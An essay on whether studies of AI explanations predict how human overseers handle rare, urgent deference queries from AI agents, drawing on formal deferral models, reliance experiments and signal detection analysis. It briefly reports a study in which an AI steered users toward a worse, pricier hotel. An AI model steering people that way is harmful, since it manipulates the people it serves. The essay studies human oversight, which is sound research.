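# Testing AI Explanations for Rare, Urgent, High-Stakes Decisions Without Feedback

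## Deference queries and the usual way of testing explanations

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a server, rather than only answering questions. When an agent is unsure about an action, it can send a deference query, which asks a human, called the overseer, to decide on the action or approve it. The agent can add an explanation, which is anything it tells the overseer about the situation, the options and its reasons beyond the recommendation itself.

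Researchers have tested AI explanations mostly by giving people long series of small tasks with no deadline. A deference query may come once in months, in the middle of the night, with a large loss at stake, and the person who answers it may never learn whether they were right. We don't yet know whether the experimental results hold for such queries, which matters to anyone who relies on human oversight to catch an agent's mistakes.

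An agent that defers hands the decision to an overseer, while an agent that asks for clarification only asks for a missing fact, such as which of two customers an instruction refers to, and still makes the decision itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how agents built on large language models can estimate their own uncertainty, makes this distinction and adds that the agent has to warn the overseer while recovery is still possible.

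### When a pessimistic agent asks

The deference query has an exact form in reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This method works badly where a single mistake can be permanent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case and can pass a choice to a mentor, which is either a human or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) already known to be safe.

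The agent holds a large collection of world-models, each a complete guess at how its environment responds to actions, and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a set share of its belief, say 95%.
2. For each policy it could follow, it works out the long-run reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest. That figure, Y, is the worst-case value of acting alone.
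3. It draws one world-model at random, in proportion to its probability, and in the same way draws one guess about how the mentor behaves. X is the reward that this guessed mentor would collect in this guessed world.
4. It draws a random positive number Z, and defers if X > Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y = 0.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case value Y is 0.40, and the random draw puts the mentor's value X at 0.70. The agent then defers if Z is below 0.30. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's own example, the chance of that is 15%. If X were 0.42, the chance would be 1%. So it is only roughly true that the agent defers when the mentor looks better. The agent compares its own worst-case value with one random estimate of the mentor's value, rather than an average, and defers only if that estimate is higher by more than the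 random margin Z.

The condition Y = 0 covers events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent can consider a world-model that fits the past perfectly and predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. A sufficiently pessimistic agent does not rule out that model, so every action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, defers.

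Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero with probability 1 if the agent's collections include the true environment and the mentor's true way of behaving. As the agent learns, its worst-case value catches up with what the mentor could achieve, and X seldom exceeds it. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, so an agent could satisfy it and still defer often for years.

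*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a finite bound on how often a simpler agent of the same family defers. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but regards a loss of size L as possible, and it yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps on which this happens is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards and w is the probability it initially assigned to the true environment. With L = 10, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 69,000 steps. The real number may be far lower, but "rare" in these proofs means rare in proportion to a very long life, so the agent may defer often when it is young. It also defers at random steps to learn from the mentor, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred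 at step 1,000,000.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that judges how far its present situation is from those it has already met, and asks for help when none is similar. The number of queries grows more slowly than the running time, so the share of steps with a query goes to zero. The remaining queries cluster in unfamiliar cases. They cluster less tightly under Cohen and Hutter's rule, where whether the agent asks depends partly on chance.

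None of these models includes an explanation. Cohen and Hutter model the mentor as a policy that takes the entire history of the agent's interaction with its environment as input and selects an action. The mentor has no summary to read and no recommendation to accept or reject. The safety result nevertheless depends on the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an unprecedented event, but the result doesn't rule out the mentor causing one.

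Cohen and Hutter also write that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into that sequence alone. Their agent avoids this problem because the mentor picks the action. The problem returns in a working system that recommends an action and asks for approval. The overseer then has to recognise a bad proposal, and the agent's explanation is one of the few means of doing so.

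### A query at 02:40

We use one example throughout. At 02:40, an agent that runs an online shop's database encounters a fault it has never seen. The main database has stopped confirming new orders. A backup is working but is six minutes behind. The agent can switch to the backup and lose six minutes of orders, or wait for the main database to recover and risk a longer outage. It pages the on-call engineer, recommends switching, and needs an answer within four minutes.

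The agent might explain that the error matches nothing in its records, that two restarts have failed and that the backup passed its last health check. The engineer has to judge whether these are good reasons to switch. If she approves and the shop comes back, nobody finds out whether the main database would have recovered on its own at 02:46.

In the formal model, the mentor's policy takes in the whole history, but she has just woken up and knows little more than what is in the message. She could ignore the recommendation and work the problem out from the logs, as a mentor would, but she is unlikely to manage that in four minutes.

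### The standard experiment

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical study. Two hundred people each look at profiles of 20 criminal defendants and predict whether the police will re-arrest each one. They judge all 20 without help, then again with an AI's predictions. Half the participants see one kind of explanation and half see another, and the experimenters compare the two groups' scores. Many studies add a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation, to test whether explanations help at all.

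Real studies follow this pattern closely. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants made a judgement before seeing the advice and could then revise it. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, and the average study had about 309 participants. Seven studies used a simulated AI.

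The tasks vary more than the format. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through sequences of 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% of the time in some settings and 64% in another. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants each judged 20 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People working alone got 51% right, barely better than chance, while the AI got 87%. Some groups saw important words highlighted, and others saw a heatmap or similar reviews for comparison. Payment tends to be small and simple. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) found that 41 of 88 papers on crowd-worker studies mentioned a base payment and no bonus.

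The strengths of this design are that the experimenters know the correct answer to every case, can assign explanations at random, and collect thousands of decisions, which lets them detect small effects. But the design also limits what an explanation can contribute. The participant has the whole review or profile on the screen, and Guo and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational person would gain nothing from an explanation, because it only reworks what the case and the recommendation already contain. Any benefit has to come from helping a person of ordinary attention use information already on the screen. The engineer at 02:40, by contrast, may get most of her information from the explanation.

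### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. The engineer overrelies if she approves the switch when the main database was about to recover, and underrelies if she tells the agent to wait when the database was not about to recover.

Researchers turn these definitions into rates in different ways. The older practice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts all cases, so the overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person ends up following. *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, which excludes people who independently made the same mistake as the AI. The traditional view counts them as overreliant. The narrower count isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires the person to make a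 judgement before seeing the advice. In deference queries, the engineer reads the recommendation before she has formed any view, so only the broader count is usable.

The two rates can mislead when a researcher reads them separately. An explanation will lower overreliance if it helps people spot errors, but also if it makes them suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, separates the two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from an AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to monitoring in general, where overseers search for cues that something is wrong.

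In the theory, each recommendation leaves the overseer with some doubt. Wrong advice arouses more doubt on average than right advice, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the overseer tells good advice from bad, and is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the amount of doubt at which the overseer starts to reject advice. A criterion of zero lies midway between the averages, and a higher one means the overseer demands more evidence before rejecting.

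Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects and F the share of right recommendations that the overseer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is the usual reference for such calculations.

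The counts below are invented. Engineers judge 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 80 right, under three conditions.

| Condition | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 82 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Explanation A | 14 | 18 | 30% | 22.5% | 76 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
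| Explanation B | 14 | 8 | 30% | 10% | 86 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

With advice only, H is 10/20 = 0.50 and F is 8/80 = 0.10. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.10) = −1.28, d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64. Both explanations cut overreliance from 50% to 30%, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only overreliance. But Explanation B raised sensitivity, while Explanation A left it unchanged and made the engineers more willing to reject advice. With Explanation A, they therefore rejected more good advice along with the bad and made fewer right decisions overall.

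A person can have the same sensitivity as the engineers in condition B but behave quite differently. The worked example in WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, has an observer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, which also gives a d′ of 1.81, with a criterion of −0.38. If the task were judging advice, this observer would reject 90% of the bad recommendations and 30% of the good ones.

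Which criterion is best depends on the base rate, here the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and on the losses that follow from each kind of error. If doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for right and for wrong advice, as the formulas above assume, the best c is the natural logarithm of

(share of right advice ÷ share of wrong advice) × (loss from rejecting right advice ÷ loss from accepting wrong advice)

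divided by d′. For the engineers with advice only and equal losses, that is ln(4)/1.28, or about 1.08, so they should be more accepting than they are. If accepting wrong advice costs ten times as much as rejecting right advice, the best criterion drops to about −0.72.

Changing the losses also reverses the verdict on explanation A. When both kinds of mistake count equally, its 6 accepted errors and 18 needless rejections give a loss of 24, against 18 with advice only. When an accepted error counts ten times as much as a needless rejection, the loss is 78 with explanation A and 108 with advice only, so the explanation is now an improvement. Explanation B comes out ahead under both weightings. The percentage of right decisions, the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cannot show this reversal because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

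Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a different way. They argue that the usual definitions conflate how often a person tends to follow the AI with how well the person chooses when to follow it. In some studies, teams of human and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet researchers who count errors in the same studies find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues therefore compare participants with an ideal decision-maker and divide the shortfall into two parts. The reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both in payoffs, so that a serious error counts for more than a trivial one.

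Actual data point to weak sensitivity. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of news headlines. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a criterion of about −0.63, which means that participants rejected advice readily but were poor at telling which advice to reject. (Berger and colleagues define the criterion by readiness to accept, so the sign is reversed in their paper.)

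Explanations did not reliably help, even in settings that suit the standard experiment. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of higher sensitivity across 16 further conditions, covering about 50,000 decisions, in which the AI explained its judgement. The dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

### The argument in premises

The case for doubting that these results apply to deference queries runs as follows:

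1. Deference queries are urgent, high-stakes, rare and single-shot (the overseer decides once, with no later round in which to correct the error or average it out), and they come without outcome feedback, meaning later information on whether the decision was right.
2. Most experiments on AI explanations lack these conditions.
3. The conditions change how people use explanations.
4. Therefore results from those experiments may not predict how well people will answer real deference queries.

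Premise 1 is true of the difficult queries but false of many others. For example, an agent may ask whether to rename a file when it can wait all day for an answer and the result will be obvious. The formal work supports only the claim that queries are rare. The urgency and the hidden outcomes come from settings like the shop at 02:40.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3, which has to mean that deadlines or high stakes change the difference an explanation makes, and not only how well people do the task. In the invented table, explanation B raised right decisions from 82 to 86. If a four-minute limit lowers the score to 72 without the explanation and to 76 with it, everyone does worse but the explanation still adds four points, so an experiment without a deadline would have led to the right conclusion about it. If the score with the explanation instead falls to 70, because the engineers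 spend their four minutes reading, the same experiment would have led to the wrong choice of design. The conditions could alter the explanation's effect in either direction. A deadline may leave no time to check the agent's reasons, while the prospect of a large loss may persuade an engineer to check reasons that she would have skimmed in a paid online task.

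## Cognitive engagement: whether people work through an explanation

Cognitive engagement means working through an explanation and checking it, rather than taking it as a sign that the advice is sound. An explanation can help an overseer catch a mistake only if the overseer engages with it. The engineer at 02:40 reads that the backup passed its last health check. She is engaging with the explanation if she opens the log to find out when that check ran, but not if she just reads it, feels reassured and approves the switch.

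Researchers cannot observe engagement directly, and the measures they can record are often misleading. The engineer may spend two minutes on the message because it is long or because she is half asleep. If asked whether she understood it, she will probably say yes, since a fluent message is easy to follow even when it is false. Her agreement is even weaker evidence, because overseers will approve good advice whether or not they have checked it. A better sign of engagement is that her answer depends on what the explanation contains. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in some explanations and seeing whether people reject the advice more often. This test can still miss engagement, because a person may check carefully but lack the knowledge to spot the flaw.

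### How long people look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants barely looked at them. Each of the 283 online participants read data on 15 university students and predicted who would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and participants got no feedback. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's reasons as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

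Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed a standard attention check, 87% failed this one. The test was harsh because it came on the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, and because a person who read the instruction might have refused to follow it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. But participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

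The time participants spent on a decision was a poor indicator of its quality. Their final answers were right 75.1% of the time when they took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than twenty, probably because they spent longer on hard cases. Participants took about four times as long with a written explanation as with a suggestion alone, which Spillner and colleagues attribute mostly to reading time.

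When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.36, close to the 0.43 from Berger and colleagues' pooled data. The written text, the format people spent longest on, multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, with a weaker effect on people who had used AI before. The researchers added the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different AI, so the comparison with the other groups is confounded. Participants who saw the text and had not used AI before switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

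Looking at an explanation can take the place of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Participants valued the explanations but accepted about as many of the AI's suggestions as before. The engineer faces the same trade-off, because reading the agent's message takes time away from reading the logs.

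### Habit or calculation

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute people's neglect of AI explanations to mental shortcuts. They draw on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, by rule of thumb, and only occasionally analyze them slowly. On this account, people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rely on that impression from case to case instead of evaluating each explanation on its merits. Providing an explanation improves the impression, regardless of the explanation's content.

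Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that skipping an explanation is a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or simply accept the answer, and tends towards whichever option offers the most benefit for the effort. They add that people weigh these options subconsciously.

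A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability q, a check exposes wrong advice with probability r, accepting wrong advice costs L, and the check costs k in time and effort. Checking is then worthwhile if

q × r × L > k

As an agent gets better, people have less reason to check any one of its recommendations. If a mistake costs $100 and a check always exposes the error, checking is worth up to $20 of effort when the advice is wrong one time in five, but only up to $1 when it is wrong one time in a hundred. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research in which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as those systems become more reliable.

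The two accounts differ on what would change people's behaviour. Suppose the agent attaches the log lines behind each of its claims, so checking takes less effort. If people weigh effort against benefit, they should check more and approve fewer bad recommendations. If they act on a general impression, little should change, because a person who already trusts the agent has no reason to notice that checking has become easy. Likewise, making mistakes more serious should increase checking only if people weigh effort against benefit. Buçinca and colleagues point to research in which even experts making critical decisions fall back on shortcuts, and on their view something has to interrupt that habit.

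### When checking gets cheaper or mistakes dearer

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted its path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test.

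In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where accuracy also rose, but made no difference to overreliance in the small and medium ones. A small maze is about as quick to solve as to check, while tracing a path through a large one takes far less work than finding it. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before it changes what people do.

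Other experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") are harder to check than a highlighted path, and a path that changes colour where it crosses a wall is the easiest. Overreliance fell further when the explanation took less effort to check. In an experiment with 114 people, it also fell when the reward for a right answer was higher, as the weighing account predicts.

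Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a similar effect of incentives in experiments with 3,132 people. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants sought and followed AI advice less and answered more accurately. But they had designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong, so a participant who became suspicious of all advice would have improved just as much as one who checked it. For the same reason, a fall in overreliance with higher pay in the maze task does not by itself show that participants checked the advice.

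*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that non-experts reviewing an AI's quality scores overruled 79.1% of the wrong scores when they had an explanation and 65.8% when they did not. They also accepted slightly more of the right scores (95.2% against 92.9%), so suspicion of the AI cannot explain the result. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, rose from about 1.9 to about 2.5. This fits the weighing account if the explanations made errors quick to see, as the highlighted path did in the large mazes.

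Much of what an agent might tell the engineer is harder to check than a line through a maze. If it says "The backup passed its last health check," she must either accept the claim or look it up. A link to the result, with the time of the check, would let her verify it in seconds. But her main uncertainty is whether the main database will recover on its own, and no explanation can make that as easy to verify as the line through the maze.

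The maze results also don't rule out habit. The participants who solved the largest mazes saw only mazes of that size and practised on them with feedback, so they could have learned during practice that checking helps, and then kept checking without weighing each case. The difference matters for a rare query, because an engineer who weighs each request would look harder at it than at the hundred harmless requests before it, and one who acts from habit would not.

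### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements by their flavour and carbohydrate content.

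In one forcing design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The table gives the results for the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

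| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter but left total accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that forcing raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the criterion from about 0.5 to 0.2. Participants seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but also more inclined to reject advice of either kind.

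When the AI was wrong, people using an interface that forced them to think still did much worse than people who had no AI. With forcing, participants and AI together got 57% right, while the AI alone got 75%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an on-call team might well switch such a feature off.

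Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% in the half with higher scores. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. The evidence for this is limited, because they analysed the two halves separately, and both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

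Later work does not show that forcing adds much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against an AI that steered people towards a hotel with a worse rating and a higher price. Half of the participants without a warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received a warning during the conversation. When the same warning came with a forcing step, the result did not differ significantly from either no warning or the warning alone, so the forcing step may have weakened the warning or had no effect. A 30-second wait also takes an eighth of the engineer's four minutes, and answering first takes even longer.

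### Rationales that persuade

Explanations that people skip may still affect their decisions. A field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggests that explanations can increase compliance without improving decisions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 challenge on health equity, and 228 evaluators decided which should go on to the next round. The evaluators were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 students and recent graduates.

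Each evaluator judged 10 to 30 entries, with a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each. They worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators working alone reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with the recommendation and 75% with the rationale as well. For entries that the AI recommended rejecting, agreement was 38% for evaluators working alone, about 60% with the recommendation and about 65% with both.

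The rationale most clearly affected matters of judgement, such as whether an entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. When the AI recommended rejection on these grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale. On factual criteria, such as whether the project had a working prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. People may be easier to persuade when there is no fact to look up. The engineer's guess about whether the database will recover is also a matter of judgement.

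Decision times did not differ between the conditions, so evaluators who read the rationale presumably spent less time on the entry. Mouse records show that evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override a recommendation to reject on factual grounds, particularly when they had a rationale. This could mean that closer inspection exposes errors, or that people who already disagree look for support.

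Adding rationales to AI recommendations increased compliance but did not improve decisions in either version of a study by Lane and colleagues. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), they report that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a less favourable version of the research, in which bare recommendations improved decisions and those with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The panel's opinion is an imperfect measure of quality, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

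Other recent experiments had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that narrative explanations made people rely on an AI somewhat more without substantially changing accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The gain therefore came from cases when the advice was right.

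In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), people accepted more of a language model's answers, right and wrong alike, when they saw its reasoning steps or a justification it wrote after answering. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Either account of engagement could explain this, because a counterargument interrupts a habit of trust and also saves the reader the work of thinking of one. An agent could likewise give the engineer the best case for waiting alongside its case for switching.

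### Tests that make people pay attention

Some common test methods all but force participants to work through an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared one of these methods with a real decision. In the proxy task (a stand-in for the decision of interest), 183 people saw 24 pictures of meals and predicted whether an AI would judge each meal's fat content to be above a given level. They already knew the true fat content, so they had to study the explanation to guess what the AI would do. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's help.

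In both experiments, the explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, people did equally well with either (64% right) but trusted the similar meals more and preferred them. When they made the decision themselves, they trusted the ingredient lists more and preferred those. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. Participants said that they understood the AI equally well with both. A designer who went by what people preferred in the real task would therefore have picked the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

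The researchers then asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people attend to them. With 11 people this is only a hint, but thinking aloud, a standard way of testing interfaces, may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

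Experiments on AI advice usually have participants judge each case before they see the AI's answer, which creates a milder version of the same problem. This order is one of the three forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think*, and it may make participants more critical than an overseer who reads the recommendation first. But it doesn't guarantee that they read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues used the same order, and most of their participants missed the hidden instruction.

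A hypothetical example shows how much engagement could matter. Suppose engineers reject 50% of wrong recommendations without an explanation. With one, those who work through it reject 80%, while those who skim it are reassured by it and reject only 40%. A study that makes everyone engage would find an improvement of 30 percentage points. But if only a quarter of engineers engage when a real query arrives, the overall rejection rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, the same as without an explanation. If only a tenth engage, the rate is 44%, which is worse than without one.

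A study that forces people to pay attention to an explanation can still show whether anything in it helps a careful reader. If nothing does, the explanation is unlikely to help someone who skims. But success in such a study doesn't show that the explanation will help the engineer, who has just woken up and can approve after reading the first line.

### Whether a real query commands attention

One objection is that an engineer would give a real query far more attention than participants give the seventeenth meal in an online task. The agent has woken her, told her that it is unsure, and left her to decide what happens to the shop's orders. If people weigh effort against benefit, she has good reason to check, and people may well deliberate longer when more is at stake. If so, ordinary experiments underestimate how much an overseer would engage, and a study that forces attention may resemble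 a real query more closely than one that lets bored participants drift.

Spillner and colleagues' data provide some support for this. Participants spent about twice as long on their final choice when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed, which suggests that people look more closely when something surprises them. A fault that the agent has never seen is a surprise by definition. But those participants had already formed an opinion before the AI contradicted them. The engineer has no opinion yet when she reads the recommendation, so the message may surprise her without giving her any reason to doubt the advice.

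Her attention may also go to the wrong place. An alarming message could lead her to check the logs, or only to reread the agent's account and then approve the request. The evaluators at MIT Solve were judging real entries, and the rationales they were shown still made them more compliant without improving their decisions. However, they judged entries in batches, and none faced an emergency. The reply may be right about how much attention a query gets, but no experiment described here measured what people do with that attention when a single urgent request interrupts them.

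## Deadlines and time pressure

Time pressure means having less time than a person would choose to take. The engineer at 02:40 has four minutes for a problem that might take her twenty to work out from the logs. The deadline could make the agent's explanation more valuable, because she can't investigate everything herself, or less valuable, because she can't check it. Researchers have tested people with AI advice under many kinds of time limits and found conflicting results, partly because the limits work in different ways.

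### What a spare second is worth

A hard deadline ends the decision when time runs out. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave people either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife, then moved on to the next bag. A reward for speed sets no limit but gives people less the longer they take. A visible countdown may hurry people even if nothing happens at zero. A heavy caseload creates pressure because other work is waiting. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out that time pressure in pathology laboratories usually comes from the number of specimens, not from a time limit on each one.

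These conditions give people different reasons to stop checking. If there is only a hard deadline, finishing early has no benefit, so a person should keep checking until shortly before the deadline. If finishing sooner is better, she should stop once the delay from another check would outweigh its likely benefit. With a heavy caseload, she can spend longer on a difficult case by hurrying through an easy one.

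The query at 02:40 has a hard deadline, and delay also costs money because the shop confirms no orders until somebody acts. Suppose the shop loses $300 of sales a minute and a check takes one minute. If the advice is wrong one time in five and the check would expose half the errors, the check is worth making only when a wrong decision would cost more than $3,000 (300 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5)). Without the lost sales, almost any check that fitted into the four minutes would be worth making. The engineer also has no easier case on which to save time for this one.

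The severity of a time limit depends on how long the task normally takes. Four minutes is ample for approving a file name but very little for diagnosing a new database fault. A ten-second laboratory limit on a task that normally takes twelve seconds may therefore put people under less pressure than a four-minute limit on diagnosing that fault.

### When nobody answers in time

A hard deadline requires a default outcome for when no answer arrives. In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues told participants that a missing answer would count as "no threat". One person in the five-second group used this default as an answer, letting the time run out on every bag without a weapon instead of pressing a key.

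Participants given five seconds per bag were less ready to report a threat than those given ten. They may have become more reluctant to raise an alarm, but some of the difference may come from bags on which they ran out of time, each of which counted as "no threat".

If the engineer doesn't reply, the shop's agent could switch to the backup or wait. In the earlier invented case of 100 recommendations, engineers reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. Suppose they also miss the deadline on one recommendation in ten, equally often for right and wrong ones.

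| If nobody answers, the agent | Wrong advice carried out (of 20) | Right advice not carried out (of 80) | Right outcomes (of 100) | Loss if carrying out wrong advice costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts on its recommendation | 11 | 7.2 | 81.8 | 117.2 |
| does not act | 9 | 15.2 | 75.8 | 105.2 |

Acting by default produces more correct outcomes, but waiting by default leads to smaller losses when wrong actions are expensive. Waiting still harms the shop because it prolongs the outage.

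What the agent does by default when no one answers in time also complicates comparing explanations. Suppose a longer explanation makes engineers miss three deadlines in ten. If the agent does not act without an answer, the number of wrong recommendations carried out falls from 9 to 7. A researcher who counted only those errors would conclude that the longer explanation had reduced overreliance, although the engineers' judgment had not improved. If the agent acts without an answer, the same explanation raises the number from 11 to 13. A study therefore has to report missed deadlines separately from decisions.

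Cohen and Hutter's model leaves this problem out because their mentor always selects an action. Experiments in which the deadline can pass without consequences also leave it out.

### Reading or checking

If the agent sends the engineer a 600-word explanation and she reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes two and a half of her four minutes and leaves 90 seconds. If she needs 20 seconds to reply and 35 seconds to look up each claim in the logs, she can check two claims. A 150-word explanation would take her about 38 seconds to read and leave time to check five.

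The assumed reading speed is probably too high for technical prose at that hour. At 150 words a minute, reading the long explanation would take all four minutes.

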